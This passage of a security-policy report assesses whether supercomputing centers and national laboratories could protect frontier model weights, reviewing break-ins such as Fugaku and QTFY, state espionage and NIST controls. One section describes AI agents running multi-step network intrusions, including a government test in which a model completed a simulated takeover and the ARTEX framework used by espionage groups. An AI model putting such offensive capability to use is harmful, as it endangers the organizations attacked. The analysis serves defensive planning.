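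Davenport's main complaint about SSH is that it was designed to protect honest users from outsiders listening in on the network. It offers much less protection once an intruder is inside a center. A user's account normally contains a list of the other machines the user has connected to, and often instructions for reaching them, so an intruder who also finds a private key there knows where to try it. The staff at those other machines hold only the public half of the key, so they cannot check whether a passphrase protects the private half or how many computers it is stored on.

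### Tianjin, 2026

In April 2026 news organizations reported what may be a far larger theft. A person selling the data claims to have taken 10 petabytes from a supercomputing center in Tianjin, China, over about six months.

Outside experts have examined samples from the collection. They can use these to judge whether particular files look like genuine work from such a center, but not to determine how much more the seller has or how long the copying took. The claims that the collection holds 10 petabytes and took six months to copy therefore depend on the word of the seller, who benefits from making it sound large.

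The claimed speed is at least possible. Ten petabytes in six months is about 55 terabytes a day, and the Texas center received the last petabyte of its recent archive transfer at more than four times that rate. If the seller has exaggerated a hundredfold, the real theft would still be 100 terabytes, as much as 50 copies of a two-terabyte model. But until someone verifies more than samples of the data, the Tianjin case is weak evidence about how much an intruder can remove from a center unnoticed.

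### Fugaku, November 2026

The break-in at Fugaku, Japan's most powerful supercomputer, is much better documented. RIKEN, the national research institute that runs Fugaku in Kobe, published notices on November 16 and 20 and reported to a science ministry committee on December 3. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) describes the December report in detail.

The intruder got in through RIKEN's public dashboard showing how busy Fugaku was, rather than with a stolen SSH key. From there, the intruder reached the internal network that staff use to operate the machine and took control of several servers on it. In its first notice, RIKEN put fixing "the exploited software vulnerability" at the top of its planned measures. The December report corrected this account, attributing the break-in to a combination of separate settings that no software update would have fixed.

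Press accounts differ about when RIKEN learned of the intrusion and how it responded. Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* says the investigation had confirmed the intrusion by November 14. TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack* describes a login attempt on November 13 that led RIKEN to take the machine offline immediately. RIKEN's timeline shows a slower response. The table follows that timeline except for the November 12 entry, which comes from Jiji Press' *利用者の個人情報流出か＝理研、スパコン「富岳」など*.

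| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| November 10 | The intrusion begins |
| November 12 | A maintenance contractor notices suspicious traffic |
| November 13, 4:33 pm | RIKEN confirms the intrusion |
| November 13, 8:59 pm | RIKEN informs the ministry |
| November 13, 10:07 pm | RIKEN isolates the system that the intruder came through |
| November 14, 4:30 am | RIKEN stops Fugaku's service and blocks outside access |
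| November 15 | RIKEN stops all remaining jobs and disables every user's login key |

RIKEN took five and a half hours to isolate the route after confirming the intrusion. At the speed of the Texas transfer, an intruder could have moved more than 50 terabytes in that time. RIKEN has reported no theft on that scale, and the path through the dashboard may have been far slower. Still, a center hosting model weights that took as long to respond could lose a whole model after confirming an intrusion.

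The known exposure covers 4,222 Fugaku users and up to 375 users of Rikyu, a smaller RIKEN supercomputer for AI research. For the Fugaku users, it includes names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Research files may also have been affected, though RIKEN says it has found no specific evidence that research results left the center. The science minister said RIKEN had learned on November 14 of a more serious loss. Someone had taken a key that gave administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026), which compares the two November notices.

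The intruder also collected 430 private SSH keys and similar credentials that users had stored in their Fugaku accounts for connecting to other supercomputers and cloud services. Of these, 233 had no passphrase, so anyone with a copy can use them immediately. The other 197 are safe only as long as nobody guesses their passphrases. This illustrates Davenport's complaint, because the centers that accepted these credentials had no way to know that more than half were unprotected.

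Someone has already tried to use a few of the credentials stolen from Fugaku. GameBusiness.jp describes attempts to connect to other systems, while 神戸新聞's *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026) reports traces of successful connections. A successful connection might mean a second break-in, but the November notices did not identify the systems involved. On the day the news broke, Kyoto University decided to require a second proof of identity for logins so that nobody could enter its supercomputer with a key stolen from Fugaku, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia.

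Fugaku's security white paper, 理化学研究所計算科学研究センター's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021), makes the center responsible for the computers, storage, software, network and building, and users responsible for their own data, accounts and credentials, which include such keys. The theft involved failures by both the users, who had left keys without passphrases, and the center, which had let an intruder reach the storage that held them. A contract between a developer and a host could divide responsibility just as clearly without making the weights any safer.

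RIKEN is treating all the keys as leaked and has asked users to cancel and replace them, which would not work for stolen weights.

Fugaku was still offline at the time of the December report. Before restarting it, RIKEN plans to separate public services from the management network and rebuild the affected servers. It has not said who was responsible. On November 5, days before the attack, the Japanese government had warned that attackers were probably using AI and combining minor weaknesses to break in through public web applications. The Fugaku attack resembles that description, which may suggest that the intruder used AI, but nothing in RIKEN's reported findings shows this.

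### How far the record applies to a host

Most of these cases involved stolen credentials. A host's risk therefore depends partly on the security of every other center where its users have accounts. The host can reduce that risk by requiring a second proof of identity, as Kyoto did. This protection is weaker against an intruder who already controls a login node and can take over a session after the user has passed both checks. It would not have stopped the Fugaku intruder, who came in through a web page.

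Administrator control is the more serious pattern. Stakkato gained it at multiple sites, intruders had it at Oslo and apparently at Bath, and the Fugaku intruder took a key that provided it. Each time, the intruders could have reached weights on the center's ordinary shared storage, unless the weights were encrypted and the key was kept elsewhere. A properly isolated enclave with its own administrators and management network might have kept them out, but none of these incidents involved an attack on one. The incidents are therefore good evidence against putting weights on a general-purpose research cluster, but much weaker evidence against a research institution keeping them on a separate system that it builds.

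These incidents are also weak evidence of how a center would fare against a foreign intelligence service. The intruders whom police identified were teenagers, and nobody has publicly identified the people behind the 2020 attacks or the Fugaku incident. Governments have blamed state services for other thefts from universities and laboratories, but the incidents here mostly show how much less capable attackers could do. When Nixon listed the kinds of attackers his community faced in 2013, he wrote only a question mark next to "Nation states."

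Part of the reason may be that the known intruders were easy to notice. Stakkato taunted a victim by email, the 2020 attackers apparently left mining software running, and the Tianjin seller advertised. A state service trying to steal a model would have no reason to do any of this. The Oslo intruder, who tried to hide by tampering with the system logs, may have collected passwords for seven weeks. Nobody knows how many quieter intruders the same centers missed, so a lack of reported break-ins doesn't show that a center can keep a state out.

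## What have state services taken from universities and national labs?

Several governments have accused foreign intelligence services, or contractors working for them, of stealing from research institutions. The evidence varies in strength. A US indictment means that prosecutors have persuaded a grand jury to approve charges, but a trial rarely follows because the accused usually stay in their own countries. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, for example, lists the defendants as still at large. Agency advisories give defenders technical details that nobody has tested in court. Security companies attribute attacks by comparing the tools and servers with those used in earlier attacks. The accused state nearly always denies involvement.

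### Universities

In March 2018, US prosecutors indicted nine Iranians connected to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. The prosecutors alleged that from 2013 to 2017 the group broke into 144 American universities and 176 in 21 other countries, partly on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and took at least 31.5 terabytes of academic data. Iran rejected the charges.

The group sent professors emails that appeared to come from colleagues at other universities, praising a recent article and linking to related papers. The links led to a copy of the professor's university login page, which recorded the password. Prosecutors said the group targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000. It used those accounts to download journals, theses and electronic books, and two websites sold the material or access to it inside Iran.

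The 31.5 terabytes taken from 320 universities average about 98 gigabytes each, or a tenth of a one-terabyte weight file. The case therefore shows that a state-backed group could collect university passwords on a large scale, but not that it could remove a model-sized file from one place. But if a computing center accepts the main university password, a professor who enters it on a fake library page also gives away a login to the supercomputer.

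Chinese campaigns have more often targeted particular fields of research. In 2015, Pennsylvania State University announced that two groups had broken into its engineering college's network. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated, linked at least one of them to China. The earliest intrusion dated from September 2012, but the university learned of it only when the FBI warned it in November 2014. The investigators found stolen usernames and passwords but no evidence of stolen research. In 2019, researchers at Accenture identified at least 27 universities that a Chinese group had targeted for naval technology. Private companies made the attributions in both cases, and the evidence in the second is stronger on which universities were targeted than on what was taken.

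Two indictments give more detail about what hackers were assigned to steal. In 2021, US prosecutors charged three officers of a provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, and a hacker at a front company. They alleged thefts from companies, universities and governments between 2011 and 2018, including research on Ebola and other infectious diseases. In a case the Justice Department made public in 2025, prosecutors alleged that an officer of the ministry's Shanghai branch told a contractor to target the mailboxes of virologists at a Texas university in early 2020. Italian police arrested the contractor in Milan, which is unusual in such cases. China denies the accusations.

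The newest evidence about Chinese operations is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit that counters foreign hackers. The agencies attribute nearly a decade of attacks to a Nanjing company that does business with units of the Ministry of State Security. In May 2024 the group used a flaw in Check Point security gateways to take data from more than 300 organizations, including American universities. The agencies do not name the universities in their timeline or say how much data each one lost.

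In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and naval research with military uses. They reported 41 different hacking tools, including one that recorded the passwords people typed when logging in to other machines, much as Stakkato's altered SSH program did. The often-repeated figure of 140 gigabytes stolen refers to the NSA's alleged thefts across China, not to this university alone.

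The accusation comes from an agency and a company on the accuser's own side, and the NSA has not confirmed it. The investigators pointed out that the tools resembled ones in a famous leak of NSA software and that the intruders worked during American office hours. The resemblance is weaker evidence because anyone could use the tools after the leak. But the accusation is plausible, since the United States has the skill and an obvious interest in the university's military work. A host outside the United States might have to consider American intelligence among its possible attackers.

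None of these university cases includes a reported breach of a classified network.

### Government laboratories

The laboratory cases involve better-defended places, and the public knows less about what the intruders took.

| Intrusion | Evidence for a state role | Response of the accused state | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 2011 | None public; the lab described a sophisticated, persistent attacker | No state formally accused | No reported access |
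| Energy Department, through SolarWinds, 2020 | Formal US attribution to Russia's foreign intelligence service | Denied | The department found the malware only on business networks |
| Phishing of Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore, 2022 | Attribution by outside experts; a later US indictment of two men over the same group's wider activity | Russia denies such accusations | No confirmed break-in of any kind |
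| Three unnamed Energy Department labs, 2024 | FBI affidavit and joint agency advisory | China's embassy accused the US of smearing China | No reported access |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, through SharePoint, 2025 | Microsoft attributed the wider campaign to Chinese groups | Denied | No known loss of classified information |

In April 2011, about 530 employees at Oak Ridge National Laboratory received an email that seemed to come from human resources. About 57 clicked the link, and the attackers infected two computers through an Internet Explorer flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The lab noticed data leaving and had to disconnect from the internet to stop the theft. Officials put the loss at a few megabytes, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte model.

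The SolarWinds attackers slipped a backdoor into an update for network-management software, so they didn't need to trick anyone into clicking on anything. Around 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers then exploited a much smaller number of them. The organizations affected included the Energy Department and its agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile. A host that installed every update promptly could still let in an intruder this way.

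In August and September 2022, a Russian group known as Cold River created fake login pages for Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore and emailed nuclear scientists to get their passwords. Reuters, which uncovered the campaign, could not establish whether any attempt succeeded, so the campaign is evidence of interest in the laboratories but not of theft.

In the SharePoint campaign of July 2025, attackers exploited unpatched flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing software on servers that organizations ran themselves. The Energy Department said the attack affected a very small number of its systems, including some at the National Nuclear Security Administration, and credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaws. Using the cloud version therefore limited the damage before a fix was available.

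### The August 2026 statement and its correction

On August 26, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains used by QTFY, the Nanjing group. It first listed NASA, the Senate, the Federal Reserve and other bodies as victims. *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reports that two days later the department called them targets instead, because its affidavit showed that the hackers had compromised only some of them. The FBI had found that the attempt on NASA failed because NASA had already patched the software.

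Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, reports that QTFY entered the networks of the three national laboratories on the list of victims in September 2024, through several zero-days in products from the software company Ivanti. The advisory specifies the Cloud Services Appliance, a gateway that connects an organization's devices to the internet. Officials have not publicly said what the intruders took from the laboratories.

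NASA could block a known flaw by installing a fix, but the laboratories had no fix to install. The same group had scanned the Energy Department's network in 2018 and failed to get in. It returned six years later with better tools, so a failed attempt does not mean that the attacker has lost interest.

QTFY's technical system also shows how a state can attack many research institutions with little effort. According to the FBI, NSA and CNMF, a scanning program called QScan had more than 200 ready-made exploits and processed over two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024. The group hid its location by sending traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial services. Blocking connections from suspicious countries is therefore a weak defense, because an attack can appear to come from a home near the campus.

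A separate campaign became public in September. *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers suspected the hacker of using large language models to develop custom tools. No university or laboratory has been confirmed among the victims, so the thefts cannot be counted as losses by research institutions, but they do fit a wider change in how attackers work.

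### What AI changes

An intruder has to map the network, find a weak machine, steal a password, try it elsewhere and start again when something fails. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses commands, runs them and reacts to the results, can now do much of this work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation of a corporate network with a 32-step attack path from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. The result shows that a model could complete a long attack without a person choosing each step. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty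 for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether the model could enter a well-monitored host. More capable models have appeared since.

Attackers have also used AI agents in real operations. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the security company CrowdStrike's findings about Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group. From October 17, the group used a program called ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. ARTEX gives a language model hacking tools, a shared record of what it has learned and a planner that divides the work among several agents. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got inside nine of the organizations and continued working there. A person still set the goals and stepped in at important decisions.

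In one of these intrusions, at a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory. Nobody seems to have replaced the keys since, and the agent used them to forge an administrator's login. Agents can easily try old stolen credentials on many systems. The unprotected SSH keys taken from Fugaku would be useful to such an agent if their owners failed to cancel them.

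Help Net Security also reports that the security company Kaspersky found a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The operators broke in by hand and later installed an AI-directed tool, which took over accounts that control the whole network in three to four days. Kaspersky found signs of a Chinese-speaking operator but did not connect the campaign to a known group, so the campaign is not evidence of a state operation.

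Attackers without state backing can get the same tools. Anyone could download ARTEX for free until its developer withdrew it in October, and copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* describes an attacker, apparently motivated by money, who used ARTEX to steal data from several South Korean financial companies within a few weeks. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google has seen extortion gangs use it too.

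AI doesn't make every attacker effective, though. In August 2026, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a Chinese hacker whose AI agent exposed his whole operation by misconfiguring a file server. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), all of his autonomous attacks failed. He also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks succeeded. A Google researcher quoted by iTnews said there was still no evidence of hacking without a human involved.

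These cases suggest that AI now mostly saves labor, which makes the staff numbers and times in RAND's attacker classes less reliable. A criminal group in OC3 may now be able to do as much routine hacking as a larger team could in 2024, when RAND published the scale. But AI doesn't give the group an agent on the host's staff or a way to tamper with the host's hardware before delivery. State services also gain, because they can automate routine work and assign their specialists to the hardest targets.

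In December, Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times story that hackers tied to China are suspected of using ARTEX to enter several US agencies' networks, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI. The claim comes from unnamed officials, and the sensitive networks may not be classified. If officials confirm it, hackers using AI will have breached organizations with far more security experience than any university.

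### Which attackers would come for weights?

State sponsorship alone does not put an operation in a high attacker class. The Mabna campaign was large and persistent, but it relied on fake login pages, and a criminal group in OC3 could have done the same to any one university. The Cold River phishing was similar. Most of QTFY's known operations used published flaws. Its zero-day attack on the three laboratories fits OC4 better, although its budget is unknown and the group also bought and sold exploits on a freelance market.

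SolarWinds is the strongest candidate for OC5. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed in 2021 that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on it, which would match the staffing of an OC5 operation. But nobody outside the Russian government can check that number, and the operation spread its effort over many victims instead of concentrating on one. No publicly known attack on a university or open-science laboratory clearly belongs in OC5.

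A host could still face such an attack. The institutions in these cases held journals, medical research, naval engineering and ordinary office files. For most of that material, a state could accept failure at one university and try another, but weights from a leading closed model would exist in only a few places. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that unreleased weights are high-value targets because a country short of computing power could use them to speed up its own AI development. It also notes that AI training and scientific modeling at the weapons laboratories often run outside the classified networks, so a thief might get the model without accessing a classified system.

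Some direct evidence shows that state hackers are interested in AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites September 2026 Google research that found Chinese hackers targeting proprietary AI research and models at AI companies and other organizations. Another Chinese group has been phishing AI policy specialists at universities, think tanks and law firms since at least April 2025. Neither finding is a known theft of frontier weights from a research host.

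A state may also have easier ways to get some of what the weights offer. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for training their own models. This technique, called distillation, gives a weaker model some of the stronger one's abilities without a break-in. Chinese developers also release capable models that anyone can download. These alternatives make an older closed model less worth stealing, but they cannot provide an exact copy of the newest one or of a version whose refusals researchers have removed.

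The developer is not necessarily a harder target than the host. The Financial Times reported in December that models at Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to sophisticated state attacks, according to the same Khaleej Times article. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems. If the assessments are right, a state might attack the developer directly and get the training methods as well as the weights.

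A host that holds any closed model that is still competitive should therefore expect OC4 operations, since states already run operations of about that class against laboratories to get less valuable material. A copy of the most capable model could draw an OC5 operation, but this is a judgment based on states' motives, as no research institution is publicly known to have faced one over weights.

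## How does research computing compare with the security levels?

A center that hosts a competitive closed model must plan for OC4 operations, so it needs protection close to SL4. No research computing center appears to have published an assessment of its own security against RAND's levels. The best available substitute is a series of publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describe how these centers' machines work and what protection their operators can realistically add.

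### The zones of a supercomputer

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones. Several of its authors work at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Sandia and universities, so the description comes partly from institutions that run such machines.

The access zone contains the login nodes, the machines for moving data in and out, and any web pages. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. Attackers can guess passwords there, take over a user's session or exploit a badly configured web server. Users who share a login node can also see one another's commands and jobs.

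The management zone runs the job scheduler, the logs and the tools that configure every other machine. Only administrators should be able to enter it, usually through an intermediate machine with its own login. The Fugaku intruder reached a network of this kind from a public web page, which separating the zones is meant to prevent.

Users' programs run on the compute nodes in the computing zone. One project can leave data in a GPU's memory for the next project to find, so Guo and colleagues recommend clearing or restarting nodes between jobs, although this takes time away from research. The fast network also lets one node read another's memory directly, which can bypass the operating system's protections.

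The storage zone holds the shared files. Anyone who connects a rogue machine to the file system controls all the data on it. Centers commonly encrypt the whole file system with one scheme, but this does not separate users from one another. Encrypting files with a separate key for each user or group would keep even the administrators out.

According to Guo and colleagues, file permissions and operating-system checks are often the only barriers between users. Depending on the configuration, administrator control of one compute node may amount to control of every node, which helps explain why the intruders at Oslo and elsewhere sought it. If a center kept weights on its ordinary storage, one flaw on one node could expose the whole file, so the center would fall well short of SL3.

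### The control overlay

The 2024 publication is a conceptual guide and sets no requirements. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) is a draft set of controls for the same four zones, and Guo, Licata and colleagues published the final version in May 2026. The overlay adapts SP 800-53, the catalog that Thiergart and colleagues also used for their SL5 draft, so the overlay and the SL5 draft can be compared control by control.

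NIST groups the catalog's controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a loss would do. The supercomputer overlay starts from the 287 controls of the moderate baseline, adds one, and gives extra guidance on 60. The details here come from the 2025 draft, but the final version also tailors 60 controls.

Some of the guidance addresses weaknesses found in earlier break-ins. Users and administrators need a second proof of identity to enter the system, and again to switch identities inside it. Administrators reach the management zone by a path separate from the users' path. The center clears each GPU before giving it to the next user.

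Much of the other guidance relaxes a control so that the machine stays fast and useful:

- Once a user is inside, connections between nodes need no second proof of identity.
- The center may leave internal traffic unencrypted if it uses a private network instead.
- Users may write, install and run their own programs, and the center need not keep a list of approved software.
- The center may skip regular malware scans of very large file systems.
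- Security tools may inspect a copy of the incoming and outgoing traffic while the original passes without delay.

The last item is a serious problem for weights. A tool that examines a copy of the traffic can raise an alarm, but it can't stop the original file from leaving, and the file could be gone before anyone reads the alarm.

NIST's logging priorities don't suit a center that hosts model weights either. NIST advises centers to log the management zone in most detail, then the access zone, and to give lower priority to storage and computing, where the weights would sit. A host would have to log those machines much more closely, which is easier if only a few of them ever handle the model.

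The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is often stricter than NIST's supercomputer overlay. The draft allows only signed code near the weights, while the overlay exempts users' own software from the control on software integrity. The overlay also leaves out two-person approval, protection against signals leaking from equipment, and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. It adds no guidance on vetting staff or choosing suppliers beyond the moderate baseline.

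A center could follow NIST's published overlay faithfully and still lack several measures that RAND expects at SL3 and SL4. NIST wrote the overlay for a wide range of scientific machines and lets operators add stricter controls. NIST also suggests that a system shared by several separate organizations may need its own overlay.

### The 2026 draft on AI data centers

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares supercomputers with data centers built for training and running AI models. NIST released this draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026, after the federal government's AI Action Plan called for new standards for high-security AI data centers. The comment period ended on September 25, and the July draft appears to be the latest version. Following it is voluntary for private organizations, but the law firm Wiley Rein says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*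 (2026) that federal purchasing rules and contracts may eventually include it.

Guo and Tomlinson keep the four zones but change what each one does. The access zone gains an AI gateway, which receives every request to a model and passes it to the right server. Because all prompts and answers go through the gateway, the operator can log and filter them and limit how many prompts each user sends. The computing zone contains many GPUs or similar chips, which hold the weights in fast memory beside the processor. The storage zone exchanges large amounts of data with outside systems and may share models with outside parties. In the management zone, the operator has to do much more monitoring, typically through a dedicated security team.

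A research host would hold a model as valuable as those in AI data centers while serving the kind of inquisitive users who work on supercomputers. Researchers who only need text answers could be allowed to reach the model only through a gateway. But researchers studying activations send code as well as prompts, and a gateway designed to screen prompts may not recognize a program that copies weights.

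Several of the threats in the draft apply directly to a host. Sharing a machine creates what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "Trust Dilemma." Users want to keep their work private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from users. At a research host, the three would be different institutions or groups, each depending on the others' security.

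Another threat comes from the baseboard management controller, a processor on a server's main board that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely, even when the operating system has failed. An intruder who takes it over can tamper with the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, and keep access even after the operating system is reinstalled. An enclave is therefore at risk if it shares a management network with the rest of a campus, since someone who broke into the campus cluster might reach the enclave's servers through their controllers.

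GPUs add further security problems. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the software around them often lacks enough monitoring and that the next user may be able to read data left in GPU memory. At a center hosting a frontier model, that data could include weights. They also cite research in which an attacker disturbed GPU memory and made a model much less accurate, which would be sabotage rather than theft.

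The proposed remedies include continuous checks on every user and device, human approval for critical actions, and chips that verify software before it runs. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend confidential computing and mention that some high-security centers could limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data. SL4 includes both measures, but the draft gives no figure for the limit and does not say which class of attacker a center should be able to stop. It also leaves the building, staff and supply chain to a related effort, even though it lists insiders and compromised suppliers among the threats. Guo and Tomlinson write that established standards for AI data centers are lacking, so a host cannot yet solve the problem by asking a contractor to build to one.

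*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, supports them. It concludes that widely used standards, including SP 800-53, were not designed for AI training. Conventional security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a building, but the links between GPUs have no comparable inspection points. The standards also include too little on checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that a training program saves so that it can recover from a failure. A host that allowed fine-tuning would produce checkpoints routinely.

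The analysis assumes a data center with one owner and one tenant. A host with visiting researchers would be harder to protect. As an interim measure, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's high baseline, one step above the one the supercomputer overlay uses. The high baseline would not be enough for SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues treat most controls in existing high-security baselines as necessary and then add their own.

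### University enclaves

Universities already run some systems stricter than their open clusters, because some research data comes with legal conditions. Medical records, for example, fall under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Its security rule requires protection against "reasonably anticipated" threats but lets the institution judge which threats those are. A hospital's research partner would normally plan for criminals, careless staff and lost laptops, and has much less reason to plan for an intelligence service willing to spend millions of dollars on one file.

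Defense research may involve controlled unclassified information, government information that is sensitive but not secret, such as some technical drawings of military equipment. A contractor that holds it must follow another NIST publication, SP 800-171. The version used by the Defense Department has 110 requirements, which NIST derived largely from the moderate baseline. They include a second proof of identity, limits on physical access, screening of people before they get access, and records of what users do.

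The department checks compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A university that handles controlled defense information generally needs Level 2, which covers the 110 requirements. The contract determines whether the university can assess itself or must hire an accredited assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient attackers who often work for a state. Government assessors check compliance with Level 3.

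Foreign theft from contractors was one reason for these rules. But the same 110 requirements have to be practical for small manufacturers, so they set a common minimum that is not guaranteed to stop a state attacker. Level 3 comes closer to what a weights host needs because it was written with state attackers in mind. But it is meant to protect controlled information in general, including many small documents, so a center could meet it without a hardware limit that stops a terabyte from leaving or a GPU that hides weights from its own server.

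A company's weights would not normally count as health data or controlled defense information, so the developer would have to require these protections in its contract with the host. An existing enclave would still be a useful start, because the university would already have people who know how to approve users, keep records and prepare for an inspection.

### What auditors have found at the weapons laboratories

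The national laboratories have more money and security staff than universities, but auditors have found weaknesses in how they manage cybersecurity. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, a September 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined the National Nuclear Security Administration and the contractors that run its laboratories and plants. Neither the administration nor the contractors had fully adopted six basic practices for managing risk in their ordinary computer systems. Their plans for continuous monitoring, for example, lacked recommended elements.

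The auditors also found that three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. Subcontractors may install and repair the machines that hold the weights. The audit is a reason not to assume that a laboratory follows every rule just because it works on nuclear weapons. But it is four years old, looked at management practices across whole organizations, and does not show that an outsider could have entered a classified network.

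### Four kinds of facility against the levels

The table compares typical facilities, and individual ones may be better or worse. "P" (published) marks an entry where a public source describes or requires the practice. "I" marks an entry inferred from the facility's purpose and rules. A published requirement does not prove that every facility meets it.

| Facility | Identity | Network isolation | Multi-user separation | Hardware supply chain | Physical site | Monitoring | Highest level plausibly met |
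|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open university cluster | Password or SSH key, sometimes with a second proof (P) | Login nodes on the internet (P) | Often only file permissions and operating system checks (P) | Ordinary commercial purchase (I) | Locked machine room, sometimes rented (I) | Limited to preserve speed (P) | SL1 (I) |
| University enclave | Approved users with a second proof (P) | Separate segment, usually reachable from campus (I) | Projects kept apart, but possibly the same administrators as the campus cluster (I) | Ordinary commercial purchase (I) | Controlled entry (P) | Required records of user activity (P) | SL2 (I) |
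| Unclassified national-laboratory machine | Second proof at entry (I) | Login nodes on outside networks (P) | Often only file permissions and operating system checks (P) | Custom system built with commercial vendors (P) | Guarded federal site (I) | Dedicated security staff (I) | SL2, with parts of SL3 (I) |
| Classified laboratory network | Cleared users only (P) | No link to the public internet (P) | Access by clearance and need to know (I) | Stricter purchasing, but largely commercial chips (I) | Guards and restricted rooms (I) | Close monitoring of people and systems (I) | SL3, with parts of SL4 and SL5 (I) |

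The last column depends mainly on each facility's weakest protections, because a thief who can read the weights through a software flaw does not need to get past the guards.

SL1 is a fair estimate for a well-run open cluster and may be too high for some. Teenagers gained administrator control of several such machines, and Bath updated its cluster only about once a year. A center that now requires two-factor authentication has fixed one major weakness, but its users still run their own code on shared nodes.

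The enclave rates SL2 because its rules cover many of the best practices RAND expects at that level. It doesn't rate SL3 because the rules don't require the special measures for weights, such as software that lets researchers run a model without reading the whole weight file. If the enclave's administrators also run the open cluster, a password stolen on one system may help an intruder enter the other.

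An unclassified laboratory machine is run by a stronger institution than a university machine, and its operators have more influence over the hardware. Shu and colleagues describe how Hewlett Packard Enterprise, its subsidiary Cray and the chipmaker AMD developed Frontier as part of an Energy Department program. A laboratory could use such a relationship to ask for better protection of GPU memory, but it would have to ask years before delivery. The scientific machines still have many outside users, and QTFY's break-ins at three of the department's laboratories make it hard to argue that these laboratories reliably stop OC4 operations. It has not been publicly reported whether the hackers reached a supercomputer.

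The classified network is the hardest to place because so much about it is secret. Its isolation and cleared staff resemble parts of SL5. But public evidence does not show that classified laboratories have the hardware limits and weight-specific tests required for SL4, though some may. SL3 is the highest complete level that the public evidence can reasonably support.

As run today, an open university cluster is therefore about three security levels below what a competitive model needs, and an enclave or unclassified laboratory machine is about two levels below. A university or laboratory could do better by building a separate system for weights, but it would have to add protections that no current supercomputer standard fully describes.

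### Compliance and resistance to a state

A compliance assessment establishes whether an organization has the measures that a standard requires, while RAND's levels are about whether a particular class of attacker would fail. Even when the assessor is competent and the organization is honest, the organization can pass the assessment and still be vulnerable to that class of attacker.

One reason is that standards allow exceptions. A supercomputing center can decide that internal encryption is impractical, document a substitute measure and remain compliant. This may be sensible for climate data, but an intruder on the internal network will still find unencrypted traffic.

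Assessors also tend to examine controls one at a time. The Fugaku intruder got in through a combination of settings, each of which might have passed inspection on its own. Even a thorough inspection soon becomes outdated because, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, traditional audits provide snapshots while AI systems change constantly. At a research host, new users, programs and model versions would arrive throughout the year.

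Assessors also cannot check for flaws that only the attacker knows about, such as QTFY's zero-days. A standard can limit the damage by requiring several independent barriers, but someone still has to check whether the others hold when one fails.

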